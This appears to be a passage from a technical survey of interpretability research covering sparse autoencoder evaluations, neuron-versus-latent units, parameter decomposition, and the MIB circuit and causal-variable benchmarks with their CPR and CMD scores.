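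On Gemma-2-2B, the soft-frozen SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. The difference in sparse probing is smaller than the 0.035 that Chanin found necessary to compare single runs. Explained variance differed somewhat more, at 0.79 against 0.85.

The soft-frozen SAEs could still learn a lot, even though they stayed close to their random starting points. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that point. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on some tests. Their explained variance was about 0.6, and only about 30% of latents with a frozen encoder scored above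 0.7 on interpretability. With a frozen decoder, RAVEL scores were 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for full training.

The experiment is good evidence that these benchmarks can't show whether an SAE has found the right directions. It is weaker evidence that trained SAEs learn nothing useful, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the evaluations rather than SAEs themselves.

### Agreement between training runs

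If an SAE finds features that belong to the model, training it again from a different random start should find them again. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports that Paulo and Belrose found an overlap as low as 30% between standard SAEs that differed only in their random start.

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely measure how consistent latents are across training runs. If the latents change with every run, nobody can reuse their descriptions, and a circuit built from them may be impossible to reproduce. Song and colleagues propose comparing the dictionaries from two runs by their mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which reached about 0.80 for TopK SAEs trained on language-model activations.

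The average similarity of 0.80 is compatible with the 30%, which is a share of latents and comes from a different kind of SAE. An average of 0.80 could mean that every latent has a fairly close match, or that most have an almost exact match and the rest have a poor one.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Suppose each activation is a sum of at most *k* directions, and no two different combinations of *k* directions give the same activation. With enough varied data, any two dictionaries that reconstruct every activation perfectly must be the same, apart from the order and scaling of their items. TopK training pushes SAEs toward these conditions, but real SAEs don't reconstruct activations perfectly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will agree.

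In a small synthetic test with 16 features in eight dimensions, TopK SAEs had an MCC of 0.97 with the true features, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. A rough calculation gives about 0.6 for two random dictionaries of this size, so the standard SAEs recovered very little. The TopK SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity, which nobody knows for a real model.

Others doubt that different SAE runs need to find the same features. According to Song and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose view an SAE as giving a useful decomposition of the activations, not a complete and universal list of features. Two runs could divide the weekday circle at different points and describe it equally well. If a model has far more features than the SAE has latents, two runs could also find different features that are all real. Researchers separately dispute whether latents are the right units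 to study.

Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the latents are right, either. Sparsity encourages absorption in every run, so two SAEs could both learn a "starts with S" latent that doesn't fire on "snake". How much consistency matters depends on the claim. A spam filter built on SAE latents only has to catch spam, so a retrained version could use different latents. But a researcher who says a model has a particular feature should check that it turns up in more than one run.

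## Which units of a model's internals should be studied?

SAE benchmarks compare ways of finding latents, but researchers can also explain a model in terms of its layers, attention heads, neurons or linear subspaces, or decompose its weights instead of its activations. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys most of these options. It calls each unit a "mediator", because an input affects the output through it, and concludes that the best choice depends on the goal.

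### What each unit can express and what it costs to find

A network has a fixed number of layers, heads and neurons, so researchers can test each one individually. GPT-2 small, for example, has 36,864 neurons, and patching each one takes one run per prompt. Testing every combination is impossible, since the model's 144 heads alone form about 2 × 10⁴³ different sets.

Coarse units take little compute to search but are hard to interpret. A layer's activation mixes everything the model has computed by that depth, so patching it can show where some information is but not how the model encodes it. Changing a whole layer also tends to have side effects. Attention heads are more specific, but each outputs a vector and usually has several roles. A neuron's activation is a single number, though the neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

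Directions and subspaces can describe a variable that is spread over many neurons. There are infinitely many of them, so researchers have to find them by optimisation. Probes and DAS need labelled data or a hypothesis about what the model computes, and the hypothesis may be wrong. Mueller and colleagues cite a model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first assumed that it tracked which pieces were black or white, but later work found that it tracked "mine" and "theirs", which swap colours every turn. SAEs need no such hypothesis, but researchers have to work out what the latents mean and test whether the model uses them.

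| Unit | What it can express | How researchers search | Needs a hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | Everything computed so far, mixed together | Test every one | No |
| Attention head | Movement of information between positions | Test every one | No |
| Neuron | One number, possibly with several meanings | Test every one, or estimate effects from gradients | No |
| Linear subspace | A variable spread over many neurons | Train a probe or a rotation | Yes, or labelled data |
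| SAE latent | A direction that is active on few inputs | Train a dictionary, then test its latents | No |
| Parameter component | A piece of the computation, possibly across layers | Optimise a decomposition of the weights | No |

Many recent models also have a unit between the layer and the neuron in size. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each MLP layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. *The Expert Strikes Back* reports that experts specialise in particular linguistic and semantic operations rather than in broad subjects or individual tokens.

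### Feature splitting and the search for a smallest unit

Choosing a unit would be easier if models had a natural smallest one. SAE latents change with the size of the dictionary, so SAEs are a less promising way to find such a unit than they first seemed. In feature splitting, several more specific latents in a larger SAE replace a single latent in a smaller one. For example, one SAE had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, while a larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

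If features stopped splitting at some dictionary size, the dictionary of that size might list the features the model itself uses. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be broken into smaller ones).

To test completeness, they developed SAE stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one:

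1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find the most similar direction in the smaller SAE's dictionary.
2. If the cosine similarity is below a threshold (0.7 for GPT-2 small), class the latent as novel. Otherwise, class it as a reconstruction latent.
3. Add the novel latents to the smaller SAE and measure the reconstruction error.
4. Swap groups of reconstruction latents for their counterparts in the smaller SAE, and measure the error again.

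Adding a novel latent to the smaller SAE tended to reduce its error, so that SAE had been missing information. Adding a reconstruction latent without removing its counterpart tended to increase the error, because the SAE then represented the same thing twice. In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in an SAE with 768. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's squared error was 2.70 on other text and 3.29 on text that activated this latent. The larger SAE's error rose less, from 2.23 to 2.52. Novel latents also appeared at each further doubling of dictionary size tested, up to 12,288 latents.

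Larger dictionaries can create the opposite problem by combining concepts that a smaller dictionary keeps apart. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square would activate two. An SAE with nine latents could have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one would be active at a time. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine combinations, even though they add no information.

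Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It described 49,152 latents using 2,304 "meta-latents", with about four active for each latent. The latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. The researchers also gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

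This is good evidence that many latents share simpler parts, but it doesn't prove that the parts are more fundamental. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and it has its own sparsity constraint. A model also has to distinguish Einstein from other famous German scientists, so later layers could use "Einstein" as a unit even if its direction resembles a sum of others. The experiments covered two fairly small models and no very large SAEs.

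Hu and colleagues argue that a smallest unit does exist. With a large enough SAE of a particular type, their "atoms" explained 99.9% of the variance in three models, and 99.8% of the atoms passed the test of whether units can be told apart when several are active. But the dictionary had to grow with the amount of data, so the atoms found depend on the sample of activations as well as the model. Near-perfect reconstruction is also weak evidence by itself, since a wide enough SAE can always achieve it. The second test partly guards against this, because near-duplicate directions would be hard to tell apart. Neither test shows that later layers use the atoms.

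### The case for latents over neurons

Latents may be easier to understand than neurons, even if they are not a natural smallest unit. Templeton and colleagues first checked whether latents in Claude 3 Sonnet were just copies of neurons. They took a random sample of latents from their smallest SAE and measured each one's correlation with every neuron in all earlier layers. For 82% of the latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

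The researchers then compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote a description of each one and used it to predict activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for latents on average. Latents also scored better when Claude rated how closely the activating text matched the description. When the researchers read through 50 latents and 50 neurons themselves, they found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts.

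The correlations show that latents differ from neurons, but not that they are better units. The other tests are more relevant, but they evaluate a neuron only by the text that activates it, and a neuron that responds to unrelated text may still have a single effect on the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on text about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and also on text about the Gospel writer John. In both cases, it pushes the model towards the token "John". An automated description based on the activating text didn't mention the name.

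Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still do different things in different contexts, so this doesn't imply that each neuron has only one meaning.

### Circuits made of neurons

Earlier circuit studies found that SAE latents worked better than neurons, but they often used "neuron" to mean an entry of an MLP's output vector. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the entries of the longer vector inside the MLP, which is what "neuron" means here. The MLP applies its nonlinear function to each of these entries separately, which creates pressure during training to align features with them. The final matrix then mixes them, so single entries of the output have no special role.

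They tested the difference on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For instance, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". They used 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 other pairs to evaluate it. Circuits of inner neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output entries, but somewhat larger than SAE circuits.

The researchers closed the remaining gap by using a better method to estimate effects. They switched from integrated gradients, which EAP-IG also uses, to RelP. RelP replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear approximation for the current input and needs only one gradient calculation. With RelP, about 200 neurons (counting a neuron once for each token position where it appeared) reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating them removed almost all of it. The SAE circuits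 were no smaller, even though they could include the SAE's reconstruction error as a node.

They also traced how the chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling the activations in five of the groups changed the model's top answer, but rescaling the "state" group did not. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

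These experiments show that researchers can control some behaviours with a small set of neurons and no SAE, but not that most neurons are easy to understand. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### How interpretable is a typical neuron?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 paper by Cammarata at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the models, tools and criteria have all changed since then.

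The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He sees this as one job that grew by association, but someone reading the activating text might count two. Ignoring weak activations also makes neurons look more as if they have a single job.

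He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for many polysemantic neurons. He trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller networks responded to broader concepts, not unrelated ones. In a small network, one neuron might respond to all cars, while a larger network has several neurons for different kinds of car. This resembles feature splitting in SAEs, except that the network itself sets the granularity, rather than a researcher's choice of dictionary size.

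The companion paper, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tests the claim in the MoE model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They report three main results:

- **Sparsity.** Ablating the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.
- **Few roles.** They traced what drives each neuron and which later neurons use its output, and grouped the results into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.
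- **Predictability.** Given a neuron's description, a language model could tell whether a passage would activate it with 95% accuracy. Activations simulated from the descriptions restored 73% of the damage that could be restored after ablating the neurons.

The 95% comes from a comparison with random text, which even a vague description can pass. The 73% is stronger evidence because it measures whether the simulated activations work inside the model. However, it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that strong activations matter most, but acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

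### What the pruning figures mean

A 2.9% rise in loss is small but noticeable. If the loss started at 2.0, it would rise to 2.058, and the model would give the correct token about 6% less probability on geometric average.

The 92.2% figure also excludes a shared expert that every token uses. The researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router chose, or 7.8%, and left the shared expert untouched. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, calculated that counting the shared expert raises the share kept to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together is more efficient, but still requires keeping 12% of them to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

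The same reply repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In all four families of dense (non-MoE) models, larger models needed a smaller *share* of their neurons but a larger *number*. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The increase was smaller in the other families, ranging from 1.4-fold in Granite to 6-fold in Qwen3.

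These figures are compatible with Arora and colleagues' circuits of about 200 neurons, because those circuits explain a choice between two verb forms, whereas the pruning test has to preserve everything that helps the model predict ordinary text. A few hundred neurons may be enough to explain one behaviour even if a full account of a single token would need hundreds of thousands.

The router may also make MoE models look cleaner. inneratom-ai found that expert neurons in two MoE models were unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. It isn't yet known whether this applies to the model Goodfire tested, where routing depends much less on the token's identity.

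### Whether the result depends on the data

An average over ordinary text can hide large errors on unusual text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the author argues that unusual text is the most important test, because one purpose of interpretability is to predict harmful behaviour before anyone sees it. The post asks what data Goodfire used and suggests testing five other kinds of text:

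- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself;
- nonsense;
- "glitch" tokens that cause strange behaviour;
- system prompts and other documents that receive special emphasis in training;
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts.

A neuron described as responding to "Colorado" might do something else on a jailbreak prompt. The post doesn't show that this happens, but Shone and Dunlap cite earlier research in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. The objection also applies to SAEs, perhaps more strongly, because changing the dataset can change which latents exist, not just how a unit is described.

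The studies of neurons and latents also used different models and tests. Templeton and colleagues compared the two in Claude 3 Sonnet by looking at the text that activates them, while Goodfire studied a newer model and focused on strong activations and their effects. A fairer comparison would take neurons and latents from the same model and use the same description method, interventions and test passages for both, including some unusual text.

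### Decomposing the weights

Neurons and latents both describe activations. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights into parts that each carry out a piece of the computation. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced one version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. It looks for components that meet three conditions:

- Added together, they equal the network's original weights.
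- Only a few are needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input.
- Each is as simple as possible, in the sense that its matrices have low rank.

For example, suppose a layer doubles its first input and triples its second. Its weight matrix splits into two components:

[2 0; 0 3] = [2 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 3]

On the input (5, 0), the output is (10, 0) with or without the second component, so only the first is needed. On (5, 4), both are needed. The method has to find such components when they are not visible in the matrix. In the small network from *Toy Models of Superposition* that stores five features as a pentagon, it found one component for each feature, even though the network has only two hidden dimensions.

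A component can extend across several layers, so this approach can describe a mechanism that no single layer contains. It also doesn't require features to be single directions in activation space. The main problem is the amount of computing resources it needs, because in the original version every component is as large as the whole network. Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey reduced this later in 2025 by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one parts, each the product of a column and a row. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one part needs only 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers.

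Their version, stochastic parameter decomposition, also trains a small network to estimate how important each part is for the current input. During training, the method randomly scales down the parts with low estimated importance, and the output should stay the same. This builds an ablation test into the search. Both studies used small networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew, so they are better evidence that the method can work than that it gives useful units in a large language model.

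### Training models with few connections

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to take apart. In 2025, a team at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks with two possible answers, they then removed as many nodes as they could without exceeding a set loss. Each node was very small, such as a single neuron or a single channel of an attention head. On average, the remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models with a similar overall loss.

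In one task, the model has to close a Python string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. The circuit is small enough for a person to check every connection.

For a given size, models with sparser weights were worse at predicting text, and the team had difficulty scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. A circuit in a specially trained model also may not match the one in an ordinary model doing the same task. Sheng and Fu's comparison of dense and sparse networks shows how hard it is to establish such a match.

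### Rules for choosing a unit

Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey proposed in 2024 that researchers choose the SAE with the shortest total description. Imagine sending a model's activations to someone else at a given level of accuracy. The message has two parts:

total length = bits for the dictionary + bits for the active latents and their values

This rule can prevent the "blue square" problem. With three colours and three shapes, all equally common, naming one of the nine combinations takes log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. Naming a colour and then a shape takes log₂ 3 + log₂ 3, which is also 3.17 bits. Describing the active latents takes the same number of bits either way, so the dictionary with six items is better than the one with nine. With 20 colours and 20 shapes, the choice would be between 40 items and 400. But if most of the squares were blue, a separate item for "blue square" could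 save enough bits to justify adding it to the dictionary.

Description length therefore gives a reason to stop splitting at some point, which sparsity does not, but the result depends on the code and the required accuracy. The shortest description of the activations also may not match what later layers use.

A second rule is to require a causal effect from the specific units used in the explanation. If an explanation refers to neurons, researchers should intervene on those neurons, not on the whole layer. The "state" neurons in the Dallas circuit had sensible descriptions, but rescaling them didn't change the top answer. A unit with a larger effect isn't always better, though. Replacing the entire residual stream at the last position can transfer the whole answer from one prompt to another, but it shows little about how the model computed that answer.

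Third, the unit should fit the question. Mueller and colleagues recommend testing layers, heads or neurons if the aim is only to locate a behaviour. To check a specific hypothesis, they suggest looking for subspaces with a method such as DAS. To explain a behaviour without a hypothesis, they suggest starting with SAE latents or similar directions. The 2026 results make neurons a reasonable alternative for this last purpose, particularly since they need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error.

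Neurons are also convenient for studying how finetuning changes a model, because researchers can compare each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. An SAE may need retraining after substantial finetuning. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so they are not the best choice if labels are available and detection is the only goal.

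Questions about structure may need a larger unit. If a model represented a sentence just by adding one direction for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, instead describe representations as sums of pairs, each with a "filler" (such as "cats") and a "role" (such as subject):

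representation = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here *f* is the filler's vector, *r* is the role's vector, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. W and b resize and shift the result. In the simplest case, with A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, the pair CA becomes [3, 1] and AC becomes [1, 3]. Adding the letters' values instead would give 4 for both pairs.

They fitted this equation to the representations of seven language models, and it approximated them closely. Replacing the original representations with the approximations had little effect on the models' behaviour. Editing roles also worked as expected. When they moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the lawyer were clever. The fitted equation also worked for "scientist" as a subject when that word had appeared only in other roles during fitting,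 which suggests that the models combine words and roles systematically. An SAE could have separate latents for "cats as subject" and "cats as object", but it would need one for every combination of word and role.

### Comparing circuit sizes across units

Circuits made of different units are hard to compare by size. A circuit of five heads isn't necessarily simpler than one of 50 neurons, because each head contains many dimensions. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a shared set of tasks and scores from 2025, addresses this with a weighted edge count:

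size = Σ (dimensions of the source kept in the circuit / all dimensions of the source)

The sum runs over the circuit's edges, and an edge's source is the module where it starts. If a module has 10 outgoing edges and the circuit keeps a quarter of the module's dimensions, each edge counts as 0.25, for a total of 2.5. If the circuit kept the whole module, the total would be 10. Four modules with 10 outgoing edges each, all cut to a quarter of their dimensions, would also total 10.

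The count lets researchers plot faithfulness against size on the same scale for circuits of heads and circuits of neurons. But because it uses fractions, a quarter of a 64-dimensional head (16 dimensions) counts as much as a quarter of a 3,072-neuron MLP (768 neurons). If the same formula were applied to SAEs, a circuit of 100 latents would appear half as large in a dictionary of 32,000 latents as in one of 16,000, even though a person would still have 100 latents to interpret.

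## What does a shared benchmark need, and what have existing ones shown?

If every team chooses its own prompts, ablations and scores, nobody can tell whose method works better. A shared benchmark sets those choices for everyone. SAEBench and AxBench do this for SAEs, while the *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (MIB; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of methods. MIB has two tracks. The circuit track compares ways of finding the components and connections that matter for a task. The causal variable track compares featurizers, such as DAS and SAEs, by how well they isolate a named variable.

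### What a benchmark has to fix

The task and the model come first, because a circuit for a task that the model can't do would explain little. MIB uses four tasks in both tracks:

- IOI, the task with "Mary" and "John";
- two-digit addition and subtraction, such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?";
- multiple-choice questions (MCQA) with the answer in the prompt, which might state that a box is brown, ask for its colour and list four options;
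- the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of grade-school science questions with an easy and a hard part.

Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied these tasks extensively, and the other two tasks because researchers had not. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that the benchmark focuses on models with at least 75% accuracy on a task. The circuit results cover 11 model-task pairs, counting the two parts of ARC separately, and include GPT-2 small only for IOI.

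A shared benchmark also needs everyone to use the same counterfactual inputs. Zhang and Nanda found different IOI heads when they changed only how they corrupted the prompt, so MIB supplies a counterfactual for every example.

MIB measures circuit size by weighted edge count and tests each method at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, so that a method can't score higher just by returning more of the model.

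A benchmark also needs a control to compare scores against. The circuit track uses a random ranking, and the causal variable track swaps the whole activation vector, which needs no featurizer.

Finally, some of the test data has to stay hidden, because a team that tries dozens of settings will find some that do well on a known test set by luck. MIB has a public and a private test set for each of its four tasks. Teams upload their circuits or featurizers, and the leaderboard scores them on the private set. For IOI, the private set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data. MCQA has only 110 training questions and 50 questions in each test set, so one test question changes accuracy by two percentage points.

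### CPR and CMD

The circuit track uses the rescaled faithfulness score, *f*, in which the full model scores 1 and the empty circuit scores 0. Everything outside the circuit takes the value it has on the counterfactual input, so the empty circuit is the model run on that input. The score rescales *m*, the logit of the right answer to the original input minus the logit of the right answer to the counterfactual input. If *m* is 3 on the original input and −3 on the counterfactual, a circuit that gives both answers equal logits scores f = (0 + 3) / 6 = 0.5, and a circuit with a logit difference of 9 scores f = 2.

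Mueller and colleagues defined one score for circuits that perform the task well (CPR) and another for circuits that behave like the full model (CMD). If *k* is the circuit's size as a share of the model, then:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve from k = 0 to k = 1, and higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1 over the same range, and zero is best.

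Consider two methods, A and B, tested at a few sizes:

| Circuit size | 0% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* for method A | 0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| *f* for method B | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives these areas for A:

CPR = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.3 + 0.5 × 1.3 = 1.14

CMD = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.34

B has a CPR of 0.90 and a CMD of 0.10. A scores better on CPR and B scores better on CMD, although they differ only where A's circuits favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does. If neither curve rose above 1, CPR would equal 1 − CMD for both, and the two scores would always rank A and B the same way.

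CPR and CMD are often computed on different circuits from the same method. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) explain in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* that MIB ranks edges by signed scores for CPR and absolute scores for CMD. An edge from a Negative Name Mover Head would therefore come near the bottom of the CPR ranking and could come near the top of the CMD ranking.

Both scores give little weight to small circuits. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) object that sizes between 1% and 2% count as much as sizes between 50% and 51%, where nearly every method already recovers the behaviour. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to 2% of the model and everything from 5% upwards would have a CMD of only about 0.03. Many published IOI scores are close to that, so they don't show that the smallest circuits work.

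Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose averaging over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale and giving no extra credit for values above 1. They compare two curves for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. The early curve rises from the smallest circuits, while the late curve stays at zero until a circuit size of about 1% and then rises above 1. The late curve scores higher on CPR (1.01 to 0.94) and does slightly better on CMD, but the early curve scores higher on their measure (0.76 to 0.59).

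### Which methods find better circuits

EAP-IG did best among the methods that Mueller and colleagues first tested on most models and tasks, though plain EAP did slightly better on some of the multiple-choice pairs. Across the 11 pairs, the version of EAP-IG that averages gradients over changes to the input had a CMD between 0.00 and 0.22, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 for random rankings. The random scores are close to 0.75, the worst possible score for circuits that neither overshoot nor do worse than the empty circuit. Circuits that recovered nothing up to half the model would score 0.75 because the line from there to the full model still adds some credit.

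Circuits made of edges scored better than circuits made of whole nodes. UGS, a method that learns which parts to keep, also performed well.

More surprisingly, exact edge patching doesn't always score higher than EAP-IG, even though EAP-IG only estimates what exact patching measures. Of the three model-task pairs with exact results, exact patching had the higher CPR only for IOI in GPT-2 small, at 2.30 against 1.85. In Qwen-2.5 it had the lower CPR, at 1.21 against 1.63 for IOI and 0.85 against 1.16 for MCQA.

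Interactions between components may explain this. An edge's exact effect when patched alone may differ from its contribution to a circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched groups of IOI heads in GPT-2 small and measured an effect of 0.14 for the Name Mover Heads and 0.74 for their backups. Ranking by these numbers would put the backups first, even though the Name Mover Heads perform the task in the intact model. When the researchers held some later components at their original values so that they couldn't compensate, the effects were 1.16 for the Name Mover Heads and 0.60 for the backups. This experiment patched heads, not edges, so it doesn't prove that the same thing happened in MIB.

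### RAVEL and the search for named variables

The causal variable track adds a fifth task, RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models), which tests whether a method can separate several facts that a model stores about one entity. MIB uses the country, continent and language of cities. The model must supply one of these facts to complete a prompt such as "Paris is on the continent of".

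The test uses the same kind of swap as SAEBench. Giving Paris the "country" features of Tokyo should change the model's answer about the country, but not its answers about the continent or the language. The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Swapping the whole vector would tend to change all three attributes, so that swap should pass when the prompt asks for the country and fail when it asks for the continent or the language.

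The other tasks have their own variables. In addition, it is whether there is a carry. In MCQA, one variable is the position of the right option and another is the answer token that the model outputs. The table gives a selection of IIA scores in per cent, averaged over layers and sets of counterfactuals:

| Method | Continent (Llama) | Country (Llama) | Answer position (Llama) | Carry (Llama) | Carry (Gemma) |
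|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 | 58 | 77 | 54 | 31 |
| Learned mask over vector entries | 68 | 53 | 66 | 47 | 33 |
| Learned mask over SAE latents | 64 | 50 | 58 | 38 | 32 |
| Whole vector | 53 | 47 | 46 | 35 | 29 |

DAS generally did best, and SAE latents did no better than the plain entries of the vector. Both SAE latents and plain entries were tested using the same kind of mask to choose units, so neither had an advantage in supervision. Arad and colleagues report both results for 12 pairs of model and variable, and SAE latents have the lower average in all 12. If only the best layer counts, SAE latents lead in three of the 12, by one point each. Mueller and colleagues add that SAE results vary widely, sometimes coming close to the best methods and sometimes to the worst.

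This doesn't settle whether neurons are better units than latents, because MIB uses "neuron" for an entry of any hidden vector, including the residual stream, whereas the small circuits in Arora and colleagues' work were made of entries inside the MLP.

The methods hardly found the carry variable. In Gemma-2, DAS scored 31%, two points more than swapping the whole vector, and in the best layer both scored 35%. The results in Llama-3.1 were clearer, but even the best layer reached only 65%. For the answer token in MCQA, DAS and swapping the whole vector both reached 100% in Llama's best layer, so the best-layer score for that variable can't show whether a featurizer isolates anything.

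### The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP is an annual workshop on the interpretation of language models. In 2025 its organisers invited teams to compete on MIB. Four teams entered ten methods, eight of them in the circuit track.

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task: Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined existing methods. Their best entry averages the edge scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG, and edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges to keep. They initialised edge pruning with EAP-IG's scores.

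Nikankin and colleagues kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how to pick edges from them. They noticed that some edges had positive scores in some samples of the data and negative scores in others. Across ten samples, this happened to 9.1% of the edges for IOI in GPT-2 small. They made three changes:

- They removed edges whose scores were unstable across repeated samples.
- They reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores.
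- They used integer programming to choose all the edges together, instead of adding them one at a time from the output backwards.

The third team, Nicolò Brunello and colleagues, scored whole paths from the input to the output.

Only three pairs of model and task have results from all three teams. Each cell gives CPR first and then CMD:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | MCQA, Qwen-2.5 |
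|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| Average of four methods | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
| Improved edge selection | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |
| Path scoring | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |

Averaging gave the largest gains in CPR, but Mondorf and colleagues have results for only these three pairs. On IOI, CMD had little room to improve. Path scoring worked well in GPT-2 small and poorly in Qwen-2.5, so a method that does well on the field's most familiar model and task may not do well on another model.

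Some of the gains were small in Nikankin and colleagues' tests on the public data. Their chosen combination beat the baseline on four of six pairs for CMD and four of six for CPR. The largest improvement was about 5% for CMD (from 0.0308 to 0.0294) and 11% for CPR. Integer programming found sets of edges with much higher total scores than the old procedure did, but these circuits were hardly more faithful. The researchers take this as a sign that the EAP-IG scores themselves don't match the edges' true importance.

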